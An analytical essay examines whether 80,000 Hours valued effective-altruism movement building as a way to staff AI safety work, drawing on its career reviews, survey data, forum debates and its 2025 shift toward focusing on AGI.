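80,000 Hours ranked AI as the most pressing problem a few months before it published the movement-building profile. It therefore had an obvious reason to value effective altruism as a source of people for AI work, but Duda did not give that reason in the profile. 80,000 Hours came closer to making this argument in other documents. In 2026, it set out a full argument for recruiting people into AI safety, in a career review separate from the one on effective altruism.

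### AI in the profile

In the profile, 80,000 Hours says that promoting effective altruism gets more people working on the areas the community thinks are most pressing. It lists these as mainly global health and development, animal welfare, and a long and good future for humanity, and says "your impact will be spread out over these areas". AI risk presumably falls under the third.

Where 80,000 Hours mentions AI by name, it lists AI among the causes that people could recruit for directly, alongside climate change, nuclear war and factory farming. It also suggests that experts in fields such as AI research and biology help the movement by using their positions to build links with the community. Neither is an argument for movement building as a way to get people working on AI risk.

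Two of the profile's objections bear on AI, and both depend on what the reader already believes. Someone who thinks one problem is much more pressing than the rest, and will stay so, may do better to work on it directly. If a movement builder's recruits split evenly between health, animals and the long-run future, two in three have no value to a person who cares only about the long-run future. The recruits' willingness to switch causes also adds little, because this person doesn't expect the best cause to change.

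The other objection is that recruiting has a multiplier in any cause. 80,000 Hours says movement building has a better multiplier only if the problems effective altruism will prioritise are more pressing than the alternatives, or if it is easier to get people to work on them. It says only that "hopefully the former is true", because the community keeps updating its priorities. A reader convinced about AI risk could accept everything the profile says about multipliers and still choose AI risk field-building instead.

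*Building an Effective Altruism Community*, a similar profile on the movement's introductory website, credits 80,000 Hours with directing more talent into research on AI risk. But this is one of several community achievements it lists, including money moved to animal charities and Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice reform.

### Where the recruits went in 2017

The link to AI is clearer in the career changes that 80,000 Hours counted as successes. According to its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), the number of career changes it rated 10, its top rating at the time, rose from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017. Technical AI safety was its "largest focus area this year", and other people went into AI policy, strategy and operations. Nine took jobs at effective altruism organisations. In its 2016 review, by contrast, moves to such organisations far outnumbered moves into AI safety research.

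More than half of the new technical AI safety people had a similar story: they were in their early to mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and had come across effective altruism without becoming active in it. They read 80,000 Hours' articles on AI safety, found them more concrete about next steps than other material, and applied for coaching. 80,000 Hours then introduced them to mentors and researchers. The movement seems to have supplied people who were ready to listen, but on this account advice about AI changed their plans.

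80,000 Hours called the community its biggest source of top coaching candidates, and wrote that "we're keen to see the community continue to grow" and send people to coaching. This was the closest it came in 2017 to justifying movement building as a way to get people working on AI. A bigger community would mean more people to coach, and more of the people it coached successfully went into AI than into any other area. 80,000 Hours also found one or two great candidates through an appeal at the end of its AI problem profile, which got about 3,000 unique views a month.

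However, 80,000 Hours did not mention AI researchers when it valued the community as a whole. It guessed that the community was worth over $1 billion to donors, mainly because pledges and a few more rich donors could raise about that much. It expected 60% of the money from Giving What We Can pledges to go to global poverty and 30% to long-term and meta charities, although AI was the main destination for careers in the same review.

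I would be cautious about drawing conclusions from the career figures. 80,000 Hours chose whom to coach partly by how likely they were to enter the careers it favoured, and it rated their career changes itself. It estimated that only 40% of the people with top-rated changes had started to have an impact, since many were still in graduate school. It also believed it had helped make AI careers a common choice within the community. If so, some of the movement's interest in AI came from 80,000 Hours' own advice.

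### The complaint of "bait-and-switch"

By 2020 this arrangement was causing friction. In a forum post that year on what 80,000 Hours would and would not provide, Todd said that more than half of its effort went on English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might enter its priority careers. About 30% went on other ways of tackling its priority problems, and 20% on a wider range of roles and problems. His list of seven priority problems included both AI and building effective altruism, and he did not describe the latter as a way to recruit people to work on AI. But he reported that 80,000 Hours had become the most common way people found out about effective altruism, and accepted that it was "not the ideal introduction for everyone".

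A commenter called weeatquince, who had spent years building local groups, wrote that one person had "pretended to be super interested in AI" to get career coaching, and that others had left because the community now seemed to be all about the long-term future. Weeatquince worried that newcomers would see a "bait-and-switch", in which people who had already settled on the answer offered open-minded advice on doing good. Another commenter thought 80,000 Hours' goal by 2018 looked like recruiting readers "to work in AI and ops" (operations).

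Todd sympathised with people who had felt misled, and regretted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented itself as a more general source of advice than it was. But he thought the remedy was to be open about its priorities. In his view, promoting causes its staff did not rate highly would give readers the wrong idea of its values and recreate the problem. He also said that broadening its focus would divert effort to "areas that we think have far lower expected impact".

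These are a few anecdotes, and Todd answers the charge of deception well. His reply is a weaker answer to the loss of people who understand 80,000 Hours' priorities perfectly and leave because of them. That loss matters even to someone who values the movement only as a source of AI researchers, because some of those who leave might have changed their minds about AI later.

Todd's account of the movement's growth from the same year was more general. In a podcast summary, 80,000 Hours described that growth as a series of stages, each defined by the resource most able to "unlock more progress on important issues". The argument applies to any cause and to whatever resource the community lacks at the time.

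### Separate reviews for effective altruism and AI

80,000 Hours' career review on movement building, *Effective altruism fieldbuilding*, makes the same sort of case. The main reason it gives for doing this work is that members of the community are willing to move to "whichever issues turn out to be most pressing in the future". It adds that one extra staff member can often bring in several more people a year. It makes no argument based on AI. The review is probably one of two on the topic that 80,000 Hours lists from October 2021.

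In September 2025, the review was titled *Help build the effective altruism community*. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours had renamed it and dropped a line that called this work "one of our priority paths" and said 80,000 Hours would be especially excited to advise people on it. The text was otherwise almost identical, and the argument was unchanged.

80,000 Hours makes the AI argument in another review, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which Gertler (2026) published in April as *Building the field of AI safety*. He writes that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and credits much of the growth to active recruitment and training. He thinks the field still has too few people recruiting and training others. Two organisations he cites expect about 2,000 people to go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, but only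 about 300 through non-research ones.

Both reviews use the multiplier, but they recommend nearly opposite attitudes. The effective altruism review favours people who will switch causes when the evidence changes, whereas Gertler writes in the other review that "dedication to the cause is critical", because committed people find it easier to inspire others.

Gertler's main example is BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. It has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. Gertler supposes that the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join. Even then, an organisation with seven staff would have added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, so the example shows only that the multiplier could be large. The job figure is also hard to reconcile with a field of just over a thousand people in 2025,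 since BlueDot's former students would then make up most of it. Either the field is now much bigger or the two figures define AI safety jobs differently.

Gertler acknowledges that recruitment can backfire. Some people think AI safety has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. He says believing this is a valid reason to avoid the work, though such people could also recruit for the parts of the field they think are beneficial. This is a better answer than the movement-building profile gives to the similar worry that the community might choose the wrong problems.

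### How people came to work on AI risk

The best evidence on whether effective altruism supplied AI researchers comes from surveys run in 2020 and 2023 by the team at Coefficient Giving that funds much of this recruitment. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, reports on them in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. The team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. Those surveyed included employees of AI companies, staff at leading AI safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers.

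In one part of the survey, people listed the four most important influences without any prompting. These are some of the answers from the 329 respondents in 2023:

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global and related conferences | 38 | 12% |
| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
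| MATS, an AI safety research fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| An online course on AGI safety | 5 | 2% |

60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Each person could give four answers, so the shares overlap and cannot be added into a total for effective altruism. "University groups" may also include AI safety groups.

Even so, the general routes come out far ahead of the AI-specific ones, which is decent evidence that effective altruism helped bring people into this work. The comparison favours the general routes, though, because MATS began as a pilot only a few years before the survey and BlueDot dates from 2021, so both had had little time to influence people.

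The survey has other limits. Not everyone in it worked on AI. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, described the earlier sample as a subset of people doing or interested in "longtermist priority work". People outside the funder's network may have entered the field by other routes. The survey team was also partly evaluating its own grants. It asked people who entered the field what helped them, so it left out those who were put off. An influence they considered important may also not have been necessary. These answers cannot show what share of all AI safety workers came through effective altruism.

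Bergal adds eight career stories from people whose work she rates highly. Ryan, who co-leads MATS, helped run an effective altruism group during his physics PhD. His interests moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then to AI risk, the kind of switch 80,000 Hours hoped for. Adam joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group, met a researcher at one of its retreats, and went to work at Redwood Research without any stated involvement in effective altruism. People have taken both routes, but eight selected cases can't show which is more common.

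The movement's priorities shifted towards AI. According to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, respondents rated global health and poverty clearly highest in 2015, but by 2024 they rated risks from AI just as highly. General outreach was therefore probably more likely to lead people to AI in 2024 than in 2015. But the survey measures what people think is important, and many respondents may never work on the causes they rate highly.

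### When general outreach would bring in more people

For someone who only wants more people working on AI risk, general outreach is the better use of money if:

people reached per dollar × share who go on to AI work is higher than it is for AI-specific outreach

The figures below are invented to show how this works. They also allow for people who would have gone into AI anyway.

| | General outreach | AI-specific outreach |
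|---|---|---|
| People reached per $100,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Share who go on to AI work | 4% | 15% |
| People who enter AI work | 4 | 6 |
| Share of these who would have done so anyway | 25% | 60% |
| Extra people in AI work | 3 | 2.4 |

AI-specific outreach does better on a simple comparison, and general outreach would need to send 6% of its people into AI to match it. General outreach does better once we exclude people who would have come anyway. The share of such people is plausibly higher for AI-specific outreach, since people who sign up for an AI safety course are already interested in the subject, but I don't know of a good estimate.

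Of these inputs, only the 15% in the table has much of a basis, since about 14% of the people BlueDot has reached now work in AI safety. Bergal's survey does not include costs or the people who heard about effective altruism and did something else, so it cannot provide the figures for the general column.

The table also omits the value of the other 96 people that general outreach reaches, some of whom might work on pandemics or global health. Counting them would strengthen the case for general outreach for anyone who also cares about those problems, but would barely change it for someone who thinks AI is far more pressing than anything else.

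### The AGI strategy of 2025

80,000 Hours made a choice of this kind in 2025, announcing a new strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum in March and on its own site in April. In the forum version, it said it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought there was limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms were in place, and that it could help more people use that time.

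In the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on its site, 80,000 Hours said it would be "focusing less on broader community building around effective altruism" and would do little or no research on careers in causes unrelated to AI.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that 80,000 Hours had come to see movement building mainly as a way to staff AI safety. If it had, focusing more on AI would have been a reason to do more movement building. Instead, it treated general community building as something to give up in order to focus on AI, and pointed to CEA as an organisation that would continue it.

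80,000 Hours did keep one AI-related reason for spreading effective altruism's ideas. It thought the ideas were especially important in jobs where people could accidentally do a lot of harm, such as those at AI companies. This supports teaching the ideas to people entering AI much more strongly than it supports recruiting people who might end up working on any cause.

80,000 Hours also denied that its values had changed. On the forum it said that "EA values" were still important. On its site it asked whether the strategy represented a change in values and answered "No — not at all." The values it listed there included impartiality and scope sensitivity, which means giving more weight to a problem when more is at stake. The claim is reasonable, because an organisation can change its methods without changing its aim. But 80,000 Hours would now do much less to help readers compare AI with other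 causes, and readers who doubted its view of AI had relied on that help.

### The debate about the strategy

The main objection on the forum came from a commenter called Rocky, who found the new direction valuable but was sad to lose the old one. Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust, search rankings and a recognised name as an adviser on many causes, which newer projects could not quickly replace. Rocky wanted it to keep at least a lean version of the broad service under the old name and launch the AGI work under a new one.

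80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it had to decide how to use its existing staff and site, and the site did not convey how urgent it thought AI was. It would keep its older articles online and still publish its career guide as a book. It admitted that it might lose some of its traditional audience, "which might even reduce our impact on AI", and so conceded that general outreach can supply people for AI work. But it said a broader approach might miss other people who could help. Neither side had figures for how many people 80,000 Hours would lose or gain.

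Rocky also argued that neglecting other causes could be a mistake even for someone focused on AGI. If AGI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work already, whether or not they believed the forecast. 80,000 Hours largely agreed. It said it would judge work by how much it helped AI go better, not by how closely it was related to AI, so some biosecurity work would still qualify. This standard doesn't help global health or farm animals, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the areas it was leaving would become more neglected. It named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as alternatives and invited people to start more.

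The strategy also depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours called the strategy a bet that might not pay off, and promised to look for signs that it was going wrong. After January 2026, it replaced "AGI by 2030" on its site with "AGI within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above one half. The later date is still soon enough to support a focus on AI, but it makes general outreach look somewhat better. In 2017, 80,000 Hours found that people took an average of about two years between first using its website and reporting a top-rated career change, and many then needed years of graduate study. Someone who discovers effective altruism in 2026 might not be ready to work on AI safety until after 2030.
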